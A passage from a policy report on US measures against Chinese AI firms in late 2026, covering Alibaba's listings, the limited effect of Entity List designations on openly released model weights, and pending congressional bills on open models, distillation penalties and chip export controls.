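Alibaba remained on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list and was contesting its listing in court, but it does not appear to have been added to the Entity List. Reuters reported in November that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, apparently not counting limits on the government's own use of Chinese models. China's commerce ministry complained in October about recent US sanctions over stolen trade secrets, but the statement in Beijing Review does not name the companies involved.

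An Entity List designation might achieve little against published weights. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, and the company still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 afterward.

Congress had several unfinished proposals. In September, lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. The House's April bill to identify and list companies that distil American models does not appear to have become law either.

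The annual defence bill offered the best chance of new rules by the end of the year, because Congress almost always passes it. On 3 December lawmakers were considering adding stricter chip export controls to the bill and wanted Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). It was unclear whether the bill would also include the penalties for distillation that Senators Hagerty and Kim had planned in June, which were the measures most likely to name Alibaba or apply to it.
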